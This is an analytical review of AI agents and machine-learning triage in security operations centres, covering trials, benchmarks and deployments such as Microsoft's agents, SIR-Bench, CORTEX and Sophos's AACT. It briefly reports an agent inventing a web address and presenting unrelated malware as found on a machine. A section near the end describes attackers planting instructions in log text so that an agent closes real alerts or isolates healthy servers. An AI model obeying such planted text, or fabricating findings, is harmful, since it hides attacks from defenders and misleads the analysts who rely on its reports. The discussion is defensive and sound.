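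*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, recommends a stricter measure, which is how often people give up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This requires asking each person before and after the advice. Bono's analysts answered only once, but the group results allow a rough estimate. If the groups were otherwise alike and a "harmless" verdict never helped anyone recognise an attack, the verdict misled about 35% of the analysts who would have caught the email on their own.

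### Skip the closed emails or audit them?

Bono concludes that people should not review the emails that the agent judges harmless, because reviewing them takes a lot of time and analysts who see the verdict tend to agree with it anyway. This argument is reasonable for a SOC that always shows the verdict. But the control group caught 83% of the same malicious emails without a verdict, so another solution is to have analysts review a sample of the closed emails without seeing the verdict.

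Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 119 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent flags 119 emails, of which about 95 are malicious and 24 harmless. It closes the other 881, including about 24 malicious ones. An audit of 100 randomly chosen closed emails would include about 2.7 malicious ones on average. The table applies the trial's error rates and average times to different ways of reviewing the closed emails.

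| Review of the 881 closed emails | Malicious emails caught (of 24) | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 100, verdict shown | 1.5 | 14 | 3 |
| Random 100, verdict hidden | 2.2 | 34 | 4 |
| All 881, verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| All 881, verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Having analysts review every closed email without seeing the agent's verdict would catch the most attacks, but it would take slightly more time than the agent saves. Analysts would need about 39 hours to review all 1,000 emails without the agent, compared with about seven to review only the emails it flags. Auditing 100 of the closed emails would take four of the 32 hours saved.

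Hiding the verdict would also lead reviewers to wrongly call about 26 more harmless emails malicious for each extra malicious email they caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and how quickly a second person can clear the wrongly flagged emails.

An audit of 100 emails would catch few individual attacks, since at least 21 of the 24 malicious emails would usually remain closed. It is more useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong. The agent's true recall is 80%. If a second check removes the false positives, reviewers who do not see the agent's verdict would on average estimate its recall at about 83%, and reviewers who see the verdict would estimate it at 88%. Showing the verdict therefore makes the overestimate larger. It also raises the chance that the audit finds no malicious emails from about 9% to 22%.

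A single audit of this size is very imprecise. The sample could easily contain anywhere from zero to six malicious emails, so a SOC would need to combine several audits before drawing conclusions about the agent.

Reviewers may also catch fewer than 83% of the agent's real mistakes. Bono planted the errors on emails that the agent had classified correctly. An email that really deceives the agent may be convincing enough to deceive reviewers too. Reviewers may also become less attentive if only about 3% of the emails they check are malicious.

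Adding some flagged emails to the audit helps keep the reviewers attentive and is also necessary to hide the agent's verdicts. If every email came from the closed pile, the reviewers would know that the agent had judged all of them harmless. Microsoft's agent also adds a card with its verdict to each incident, so somebody would have to give the reviewers the emails separately, as Bono did for the control group. After the reviewers have decided, they can read the agent's explanation, which may correct some of their false positives. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces overreliance.

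Audits could also improve the agent. Analysts can change one of its verdicts, explain why in plain language and choose to save the explanation as a lesson for similar emails. If they review only "malicious" verdicts, almost all their corrections will concern harmless emails that the agent flagged. Those lessons could make the agent more likely to close emails, and few others would make it more cautious. Another safeguard is to require stronger evidence before the agent closes an alert. A design that included this requirement cut missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% on a benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

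In a preview version, Microsoft has extended the agent beyond phishing, with the same closing rule, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, such as signs of cryptocurrency mining or an attacker trying common passwords on many accounts. Bono's trial did not test these alerts, and analysts cannot yet teach the agent about them. According to the documentation, the agent's performance page shows its daily activity, the average time it takes and the computing capacity it uses, none of which would reveal that it was closing alerts about real attacks.

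Practitioners seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' false statements. They worried most that a trusted model would let an attack through. Many still wanted to adopt the technology, partly because of competitive pressure.

### How far the trial's results apply

Microsoft developed the agent, ran the trial and uses the results in its marketing. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups more reliable, but Microsoft still had influence over which measures to emphasise. The abstract reports that analysts did not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts. It omits the rise in missed attacks after wrong "harmless" verdicts, although Bono reports that result openly in the main text.

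The small number of emails is a more serious problem. The malicious emails all came from a set of 11 reported at one company, and only about five or six people in the Aware group saw each email with a wrong "harmless" verdict. A few especially convincing explanations could have produced much of the effect, and Bono does not give results for individual emails. The significance tests may therefore overstate how certain the finding is for phishing in general.

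Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%: four from the control group, three from the Aware group and six from the Blind group. These exclusions probably did not create the main behavioural result. Assuming the 167 are the people who remained, the miss rates would be 23% for the control group and 44% for the Aware group even if all four excluded control analysts had missed the planted attack and all three excluded Aware analysts had caught it.

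The analysts were also outsiders who did not know which newsletters, suppliers and internal messages were normal at Microsoft. This may be one reason the control group cleared only 65% of the harmless emails. Junior analysts at the SOC in Eindhoven correctly dismissed 95% of harmless alerts, although they handled a different kind of alert. An experienced in-house team might gain less precision from the agent than Bono's analysts did.

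The trial also observed people using the agent for the first time. Bono did not test whether people would come to distrust it after seeing mistakes, or trust it more after months of correct verdicts. Microsoft's trial of an agent that manages login rules, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), did not measure overreliance.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

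The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports another randomised study, with 148 participants who had varying experience in security operations centre (SOC) work and incident response. The Alliance is a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. One group used an AI agent from Dropzone AI that investigates alerts for analysts, while the other used ordinary security tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

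Participants investigated two simulated alerts that had already passed a first triage, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. The Cloud Security Alliance counted an answer as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the alert needed further action. The accuracy figures below come from the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), and the times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

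| Alert | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI | Minutes with AI | Minutes without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 58 | 105 |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 30 | 78 |

The advertised improvement of "22–29%" is therefore in percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without AI. Those figures would make the advantage much smaller, but they are inconsistent with the Alliance's own results.

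Dropzone had a direct interest in the outcome. It says on its blog that it commissioned the study, but calls the study independent in another article. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supported the project without influencing the content, and says that the Alliance's own researchers analysed the data. Dropzone could have commissioned the study without influencing its content, but a company that commissions a study of its own product usually has some influence over the research question.

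The results suggest that analysts do better with the agent on these two alerts, but they provide little evidence about whether analysts can catch the agent's mistakes. The Alliance mentions no planted errors in its accounts, and if the agent reached the right conclusion, a participant could score well by copying it. Two alerts are also too few to show how the agent affects false positives across a normal queue.

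The Alliance also found that participants investigated the second alert less thoroughly than the first. Those without AI covered 29% fewer of the expected steps, and those with AI covered 16% fewer. The Alliance attributes this decline to fatigue, but the two alerts were different, so the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly.

Both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, though the group without AI got about a third of its answers wrong. Virtualization Review treats these ratings as evidence against overreliance, but an analyst who copied a wrong verdict from the AI could be just as confident.

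## AI agents that investigate alerts and recommend or take action

Microsoft's phishing agent receives the email it has to judge, along with the links and attachments. Most alerts come with much less information. An alert may record only that a machine contacted a suspicious address, and an analyst then has to find out which machine it was, who uses it and what else it did. Several companies now sell language-model agents that gather this information. Some agents only write a report for an analyst, while others close alerts, raise new ones or act on the network.

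### How an agent works through an alert

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the researchers built for the SOC of a large university. Two of them worked there as analysts and modelled the agent on the team's procedure. When an alert reports traffic to an outside address, the agent first looks the address up in threat-intelligence services, which collect reports about harmful addresses and files. It then searches the SIEM for the internal machine involved. The SIEM returns a network address that may belong to different devices on different days, so the agent checks which device had it at the time and who owns that device. Each search depends on the result of the one before. When the agent has enough evidence, it writes a report with a verdict and a recommended action.

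The language model can search the logs only through an ordinary program, which runs each search the model requests and returns the result. That program also limits what the agent can do. The university's agent could only read data, so a failed investigation wasted some time but changed nothing on the network. Other designs give the model less freedom. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2025) describes several language models that choose some of their own searches within a largely fixed sequence of steps.

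The hard part for an agent is deciding when to stop searching. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five common designs on 1,247 alerts, using the same searches and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025. The search-by-search design, which the university used, dismissed 98.6% of the alerts about attacks when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

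Agents got more decisions wrong after reviewing their own answers. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 right ones to wrong.

### SIR-Bench: staged attacks in copies of real cloud systems

Amazon's cloud division reports much better results for its own agent, on a test that it also built. The test, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), checks whether an agent investigates an alert or only rewords it. It uses 129 incident patterns from the company's internal records, with customers' details removed. For each pattern, a program sets up a small cloud system like the original, with servers, storage and user accounts. The program then carries out the attack from a machine in a separate account, so the logs record a staged attack that actually ran.

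A language model produced variations with different names, regions and techniques. Security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or left too few traces. The finished benchmark has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 harmless. The harmless cases had to look suspicious enough to raise an alert, so they include administrators' legitimate work, storage deliberately made public, and access by partner companies. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it. They agreed on 94.2% of the verdicts.

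| Type of case | Attacks | Recognised | Harmless cases | Correctly dismissed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Password guessing | 135 | 99.3% | 59 | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 97.3% | 112 | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 94.0% | 75 | 82.7% |
| Malicious files | 54 | 96.3% | 73 | 47.8% |
| Published total | 475 | 97.1% | 319 | 73.4% |

Averaged over ten runs, the agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks and wrongly escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases. However, the figures for the four types in the last column imply about 100 wrong escalations, not 85, which would mean the agent correctly dismissed 69% of the harmless cases.

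The agent did worst on harmless cases involving suspected malicious files, escalating more than half of them. It had only the log of actions in the cloud account, which does not show what programs do inside a server. An agent that lacks the evidence to judge a case can still flag nearly every attack by escalating most cases.

Begimher and colleagues also checked whether the agent found facts that were not in the alert, such as which other accounts an attacker had opened with a stolen key. They report that it found 41.9% of the facts the engineers expected. This figure is doubtful too, because it equals the result for the best of the four types, while the average across all four is about 34%. By either figure, the agent usually reached the right verdict but missed most of what a team would need to know to contain the attack.

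For comparison, experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false positives, according to the paper. Those ranges come from general operational data, and analysts did not review the benchmark's 794 cases, so the benchmark cannot show that the agent is better than people. Operational data also tends to overstate analysts' recall because it leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

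### What these rates mean for 10,000 alerts

In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are attacks, and 84% of the agent's escalations were right. Attacks make up a far smaller share of a real alert queue. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks and that the agent makes mistakes at the published rates.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,638 | 7,262 | 9,900 |
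| Total | 2,735 | 7,265 | 10,000 |

Analysts would open 2,735 alerts instead of 10,000, which cuts their work by nearly three quarters. But only 97 of those 2,735 alerts would be real, a precision of about 3.5%. The agent keeps almost every real alert and dismisses 73% of the harmless ones, but harmless alerts outnumber real ones 99 to 1 before filtering and 27 to 1 after it. For half of the escalated alerts to be real, the agent would have to dismiss 99% of the harmless ones.

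The three real alerts among the 7,265 closed ones would be very hard to find. A random audit of 100 closed alerts would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of them.

How much this helps depends on the number of alerts. Automatic blocking left the Illinois centre with 13,800 alerts a day, and an agent with these error rates would pass on about 3,700 of them. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 77 full-time analysts, and the centre has a team of nine. The real numbers could be quite different, because SIR-Bench tests cloud accounts and the centre's alerts concern network traffic, but even a better agent would probably need other software to group or filter the alerts first.

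### Dividing the work among several agents

Some developers try to reduce mistakes by giving each agent a narrower job. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), from George Mason University and the security vendor Fluency Security, uses an orchestrator agent to run the process. A second agent identifies the type of alert and sends it to one or more of seven procedures, such as those for new user accounts or unusual file access. Other agents then query the logs according to each procedure. For logins from two places, they escalate the alert if the places are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have travelled between them in the time between logins. A final agent combines the findings into a report.

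An alert goes to a person if any procedure calls for escalation. This rule makes misses rarer but false positives more common, as happens when either of two reviewers can escalate an alert.

| | One agent, no searches | One agent with searches | CORTEX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 on alerts that need action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Published "false-positive rate" | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |
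| Text processed (tokens) | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |

CORTEX was more accurate than a single agent but took over three times as long and processed nearly six times as much text. The 14.2% false-positive rate is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues say they computed it on alerts that the system had judged not to need action. Taken literally, that would make it the share of dismissed alerts that did need action, or missed threats. They may have meant the usual definition, but they did not publish recall, which would have settled the question.

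*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* also divides the work and tests which part helps. A "strategist" agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict. An "adversary" agent, which sees the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps, and a "judge" agent decides. The judge may close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough. This design cut missed attacks to 3.1%.

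The improvement in recall probably comes from how the strategist searches, including its instruction not to treat an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless, rather than from the debate between the agents. The judge overturned the strategist in 31 of 1,247 cases and was right every time, but all 31 were false positives, so it never caught an attack that the strategist had dismissed. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the strategist alone found the same share of attacks as the full team (92.6%) while processing less than a fifth as much text.

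The benchmark was also unusually easy in one respect. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, which is better than any of the agents did. Nobody would know that in advance on a real network, but the researchers adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, so the agents may have benefited from the pattern. In a second scenario, the agents caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging but a small sample. In the main test, they missed one of the only two alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights, which is more serious than a scan.

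### Microsoft's agent for attacks that other alerts missed

Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent searches for attack activity that the existing alerts have missed and raises new alerts about it, rather than sorting the queue. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), written by two Microsoft employees, explains how the agent works.

The agent starts from incidents that other Microsoft software has ranked as important. It collects records about the users, machines and addresses involved and arranges them in a timeline. A planning step then lists possible explanations, including ordinary administrative work, and a second step searches the timeline for evidence for and against each one. This search leaves out the existing alerts because they could bias the model towards finding an attack. After two rounds, the agent drafts an alert about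 anything new.

The software checks the draft before an analyst sees it and withholds alerts that lack supporting evidence, repeat something already known or don't fit the required format. These checks may also withhold a correct finding that the model expressed badly, and no analyst would know about it. Freitas and Gharib do not report how many of the withheld findings were real.

Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%. This is much higher than the 3.5% in the example, partly because the agent starts with incidents already likely to be real. Customers also chose which alerts to grade, and may have been more likely to grade memorable ones. The grades came from 208 organisations, and the ten most active supplied only 23% of the grades, so the result is not due to just a few enthusiastic customers.

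Microsoft estimated what the agent misses by testing it on ten complicated incidents. It hid the alerts about one phase of each attack, left about ten other alerts per incident visible, and checked whether the agent could find the hidden phase from the remaining records. With the newer model GPT-5.4, 97% of the agent's findings were right, but it found only 66% of the hidden activity. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the customers graded the agent running an older model, GPT-4.1, which did worse on this test.

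Investigating a single incident took a median of 28 minutes and cost a median of $2.04 in model fees. About 0.4% of 236,000 jobs, or roughly 900, failed even after repeated attempts. A customer who sees no new alert needs some way to tell whether the agent found nothing or never finished.

These figures come from the seller, but Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) reports that almost none of the other companies selling such agents have published comparable precision, cost or failure rates. Ndichu and colleagues classify vendors' production results separately from peer-reviewed trials with analysts, which seems right for these figures too.

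### What analysts did with an agent's reports

The university study is useful because its researchers had no product to sell, although they built the agent themselves. Six analysts used the agent on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. It used a fairly small model running on the university's own hardware. The paper's counts imply the following verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
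|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of the tickets. Local knowledge explains many of the differences. Fifteen of the "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign concerned a service that makes a private device reachable from the internet. The analysts knew this was ordinary at a university where students run their own equipment.

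The analyst deleted the agent's recommended action on 34 tickets. On two of these, somebody had already taken the action. An agent with authority to act might therefore have taken up to 32 steps that an experienced analyst thought unnecessary.

Nobody overturned any of the 38 "benign" verdicts, and they may all have been right. But analysts in the phishing trial often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts, and in this study too, analysts saw the agent's answer before giving their own. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the agent's accuracy. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

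The analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The analysts used it more after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The model could only produce text, so a screenshot proved that a result was not invented.

A genuine source did not prove that the agent's result was relevant. In the study's clearest mistake, an alert included a link to a page about a known piece of malware as background reading. The agent looked it up and reported the malware as if it had been found on the machine. The page was genuine but had nothing to do with the machine. On another ticket, the agent invented a web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

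The three most frequent users estimated that the agent saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but there was no measured comparison with tickets they handled alone.

### Giving an agent authority in stages

An organisation can begin with an agent that makes recommendations, as the university did, and compare them with what analysts decide. This is a middle option between an agent that only writes reports and one that runs the SOC. A wrong recommendation does little harm at this stage, and the comparison gives the organisation local error rates on which to base any further step.

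The next step is to let the agent close duplicates. Closing a duplicate of a wrongly closed alert misses the attack again. If an agent had dismissed the first of the 1,069 website-login alerts in the Illinois break-in and closed the rest as repeats, almost all of the evidence would have disappeared from the queue. It is safer to attach duplicates to a case that is still open, and to reopen a closed case if repeats rise sharply or the same machine sets off a different kind of alert.

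After that, the agent might take actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking an outside address for an hour or isolating one employee's laptop. Whether it should wait for approval depends on what waiting costs. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the harm an attacker would do during the wait, and *D* the cost of disrupting harmless work. Acting at once is better when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

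*L* would have to be more than 27 times *D* at a precision of 3.5%, as in the example of 10,000 alerts, but only more than a quarter of *D* at a precision of 80%. An organisation could therefore let an agent isolate laptops without approval in the few kinds of case where it is nearly always right, and require approval in the others. The isolation should also end automatically unless somebody confirms it.

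Actions on critical systems should need a person's approval. Isolating the server that handles every employee's login could stop the whole organisation from working, and some of the damage would remain after the server came back. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* also recommends human review of high-impact decisions. Approval requests have to be rare enough for people to consider them properly. If an agent asked for approval on all 2,735 escalated alerts, a person spending even one minute on each would need about 46 hours.

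These limits belong in the program that carries out the agent's requests, because a model may not follow a written instruction. The university's agent could not have disabled an account, whatever the model output, because it had no command for doing so. Limits are harder to set for an agent that needs to act. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists how agents can act within acceptable operational risk as an open problem.

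### The dispute over autonomous SOCs

The best argument for more autonomy is that many alerts get no human review anyway. According to Freitas and Gharib, Microsoft's internal measurements show organisations with up to 232 incidents a day, 51% of which nobody resolves. This is a vendor's figure, but the unread queue in Illinois suggests that the problem is real. If a team can read only 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts in the example and picks them at random, it will find about ten of the 100 real ones. If it picks 1,000 at random from the agent's 2,735 escalations, it will find about 35. The agent closes three real alerts, but the team would have missed most of those without it.

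The other argument for these agents is speed. CORTEX took two and a half minutes for an alert, while one of the university analysts estimated that handling one by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. Vendors promise more than speed. Microsoft claims on its product page, *Dynamic Threat Detection Agent*, that the agent reduces noise and needs no tuning. An agent that adds alerts cannot by itself shorten the queue, though it may help analysts see which incidents are serious.

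*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* is based on interviews with 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation, but they blamed their own SOCs' lack of readiness and people's overreliance on the models more than the models themselves. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these opinions concern models that are now well out of date.

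These practitioners feared missed attacks most, while many SOCs avoid automatic actions for fear of interrupting business. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated will call within minutes, but nobody complains when an agent closes the alert for a real attack. An organisation that judges its agent by complaints will therefore hear mostly about wrongful isolation and may make the agent less cautious about closing alerts.

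The evidence justifies letting an agent sort an alert queue that people cannot finish, provided that somebody audits the alerts it closes. The evidence for letting the agent act on its verdicts is much weaker. SIR-Bench, CORTEX and the university study all measured reports and decisions, and none let an agent isolate a machine or disable an account.

### Misleading text in logs

Prompt injection is a particular danger for agents that read logs, because attackers control some of the text in them, such as file names, account names and email subject lines. They can plant instructions to the model or an innocent explanation of the attack. A language model may act on the meaning of this text, whereas a traditional rule only checks it for a match.

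Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that attackers may control their agent's input. Microsoft uses filters against planted instructions and requires the model's answers to follow a fixed format. The format prevents some kinds of harmful output, but a false "benign" verdict can still fit it. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* repeatedly raised this danger, although it was not on the interviewers' list of risks.

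The published accuracy figures do not cover instructions that an attacker plants in the logs. Begimher and colleagues leave tests of such instructions for future work, and Wei and colleagues list them among the weaknesses of their system. An agent that recognises 97% of staged attacks could do worse against an attacker who knows that a language model will read the logs. Read-only access limits the harm to a wrong report. If the agent can also close alerts, a planted sentence could hide an attack, and if it can isolate machines, an attacker might trick it into disconnecting a healthy server. The same text could mislead an approver who reads only the agent's summary. The approval screen should therefore show the original records, clearly marked as untrusted, and the agent's reasons should rest on at least one source that the attacker could not have written to.

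## AACT: a system that learns from analysts' decisions

A language-model agent investigates every alert from scratch, even if analysts have already closed a hundred like it that week. A faster approach is to predict what an analyst would do with an alert, based on past decisions about similar ones. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe such a system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. It was used at Sophos, a security vendor that also runs a SOC for its customers. AACT closes alerts that analysts would probably dismiss and ranks the rest by urgency. It takes about three seconds per alert, while CORTEX took two and a half minutes. Two of the three researchers worked at Sophos, so this is again a company's evaluation of its own system.

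### What the model learns from

AACT uses few details of the alert itself. Most of its inputs summarise what analysts recently did with similar alerts. Two alerts are similar if they report the same kind of suspicious behaviour, or if they come from the same customer and involve the same user, machine or other item. The most important input is

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated / alerts that analysts dealt with.

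AACT calculates this rate over the past day, week and 30 days for each category of alert at the customer, for the same category across all customers, and for the users and machines in the alert. If analysts handled 40 alerts about unfamiliar logins at a company in the past week and investigated two, the weekly rate is 5%. When an alert involves several users or machines, AACT uses the highest rate among them, because one recently compromised account is enough to justify an investigation.

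Other inputs include how often analysts labelled similar alerts malicious, how long ago the category last appeared, and how late in an attack the reported behaviour usually occurs. The 30-day rates reflect a customer's constant background noise, such as the same alert set off by a scanner every night, while the one-day rates change when an attack begins. Analysts' decisions enter the rates within five minutes, so the model can respond to them without retraining.

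The model learns to predict whether analysts will put an alert into an investigation, which Sophos sends to the customer with advice on what to do. Alerts that analysts leave out immediately get the label "benign". Training therefore treats the analysts' decisions as the correct answers.

The training data came from the 1,202,868 alerts that remained over six months after other software had removed duplicates and applied filters. AACT was already running and had closed 728,834 of these alerts. The researchers left those out so that the model would not learn from its own verdicts. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034, or 34%. The researchers always trained the model on older alerts and tested it on newer ones, because a random split would have given it information about later attacks.

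### The threshold and the miss rate

For each new alert, the model estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate it, and AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold. Based on the published precision and recall, a threshold of 0.5 would have closed about two thirds of the test alerts and missed 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. A more cautious threshold closed 34% of the alerts and missed 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated. Including the 728,834 alerts that AACT had already closed raises the share closed to 74%.

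In live use, AACT closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts over six months, with a reported miss rate of 1.36%. To estimate the misses, the system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. Each category makes up an equal share of the sample, so that a few very common categories don't dominate it. This is a good way to look for misses, but Turcotte and colleagues don't give the sample size, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They also don't say whether they weighted each category by its real size. The overall rate is correct only if they did, because the sample contains a larger share of alerts from rare categories than the full set does.

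It is also unclear what the 1.36% is a percentage of. Elsewhere in the paper, the miss rate is the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. By that definition, AACT would have missed about 5,700 alerts if 13% of the live alerts deserved investigation, roughly as in the training period. But a sample of closed alerts most directly measures the share of them that were closed wrongly. If the 1.36% is that share, AACT wrongly closed about 25,700 alerts. The paper adds that the misses amounted to less than one alert per customer per week, which could fit either number if the SOC had at least a thousand customers.

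In all but two of the cases where AACT missed an alert, the same event set off other alerts that it passed on correctly, so analysts could still catch the attack. The two exceptions were found later, and both happened because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. These counts include only the misses that somebody noticed, and analysts checking the sample can miss attacks too.

### Earlier systems

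The idea of learning from analysts is older than AACT. Researchers at MIT and the company PatternEx presented a system called AI2 in 2016. Each day, it picked out the strangest events, analysts labelled them, and the model trained again with the new labels. Its developers reported that it detected about 85% of attacks. Letting software choose which examples people label is called active learning. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2022 study in which a similar method made labelling about three times as efficient, but only in a simulation.

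DeepCASE, from 2022, is designed to apply one human decision to many alerts. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*. For each alert, a neural network estimates which earlier alerts about the same machine matter. The software then groups similar sequences of alerts, an analyst labels a few examples from each group, and the software gives the whole group the label of its most dangerous example. DeepCASE passes an alert to an analyst if the network's confidence is low, if the sequence contains a new type of event, or if no group is similar enough. Its developers reported that it cut analysts' manual work by about 90%.

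Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCASE on a public collection of simulated attacks. AACT found 91% of the attack alerts and DeepCASE found 67%. The DeepCASE figure treats alerts it declined to classify as missed, although analysts would normally see those. When the researchers left those alerts out, DeepCASE found 93%. They also tested a simpler method that scored each alert by how often its category had recently been malicious. It found 88% of the attack alerts while closing as many alerts as AACT did. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping a good record of past decisions, although AACT had a clearer advantage over a simple rate on the Sophos data.

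In 2024, Microsoft described a guided response system that learned from customers' grades like those in GUIDE. It suggests a verdict, shows similar past incidents and recommends a response. Unlike the customers' grades, AACT's labels do not separate benign triggers from false alarms.

### From a verdict to a new version

Suppose an analyst closes an alert about network scanning because the scans came from the company's own vulnerability scanner. The analyst's verdict becomes a label, which is more useful if it includes the reason and the scanner's address. The SOC can then retrain the model, which takes about 26 minutes at Sophos, or an engineer can add an exception for that scanner to the detection rule.

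Before using the new version, the team should run it on recordings of past attacks, including scans by intruders, and check that it still raises every alert that mattered. The next step is a limited release, in which the new version might only record which alerts it would close, or might close alerts for a few customers while the old version serves the rest. If the results are good, the team can extend it to everyone.

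The team then has to watch for drift, a change in attacks or ordinary activity that makes past decisions a worse guide to new alerts. Sophos monitors AACT's performance on dashboards that use the sampled alerts. Its researchers don't describe rerunning known attacks or doing a limited release, although their tests on newer alerts partly serve the same purpose as a rerun.

### How the model learns the wrong lesson

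Analysts' mistakes become part of the data AACT learns from. Suppose a rare category produced four alerts last week and one was a real attack. The investigation rate is 25% if the analyst recognises the attack, but if the analyst dismisses it, the rate is 0% and the next attack of this kind starts with a lower score. Turcotte and colleagues say that customers report most labelling errors before the model trains on them, but the rates use the wrong label within minutes. The comparison with DeepCASE could not reveal this problem, because the researchers took every label from the dataset's record of the attacks rather than from analysts.

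They suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts share. The earlier study of 12 SOC analysts casts some doubt on both ideas, since neither experience nor agreement reliably indicated good reasoning.

Correct decisions can also lead AACT to misjudge later alerts. If analysts close the scanner's alerts every night, the category's investigation rate at that company falls towards zero. An intruder who scans the same network from another machine sets off an alert in the same category. AACT has some protection against this because it checks how long ago each machine last set off an alert in that category. An exception limited to the scanner's address is safer, because alerts about every other machine continue as before.

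Turcotte and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation unlikely, because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough for analysts to keep dismissing the alerts. At a company with a noisy scanner, though, the attacker would not have to do this, because the scanner would already have lowered the score.

Alerts that software closes without human review produce no labels. Suppose one category at a company produces 1,000 alerts a week, five of them real, and the system closes them all. Attackers then start to use the method behind those five more often.

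| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts per week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real attacks | 5 | 100 |
| Attacks seen by analysts, without a sample | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of attacks in a random sample of 50 | 0.25 | 5 |

Without a random sample, the data look the same in both weeks, even though attacks have become 20 times as common. If the system counted its own closures as human decisions, it would record 1,000 more harmless alerts each week, and its confidence in the mistaken closures would rise. With a random sample of 50, analysts would have a 99.5% chance of receiving at least one attack after the change.

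A sample of ten would miss them all about 35% of the time. Larger samples for every category would quickly require a lot of reviewing, since Sophos had about 4,000 categories and even ten alerts from each would mean 40,000 reviews. A change at a single customer could still go unnoticed.

A model can misjudge new attack methods even when every old label is right. Wei and colleagues warn that models trained on past decisions can fail on new patterns and need a lot of carefully maintained history. In AACT, a category with no history gets an investigation rate of zero, the same as one that analysts have always dismissed. The model can partly distinguish the two by using the number of past alerts and the time since the last one. The researchers mention a statistical estimate as a better solution but did not use it.

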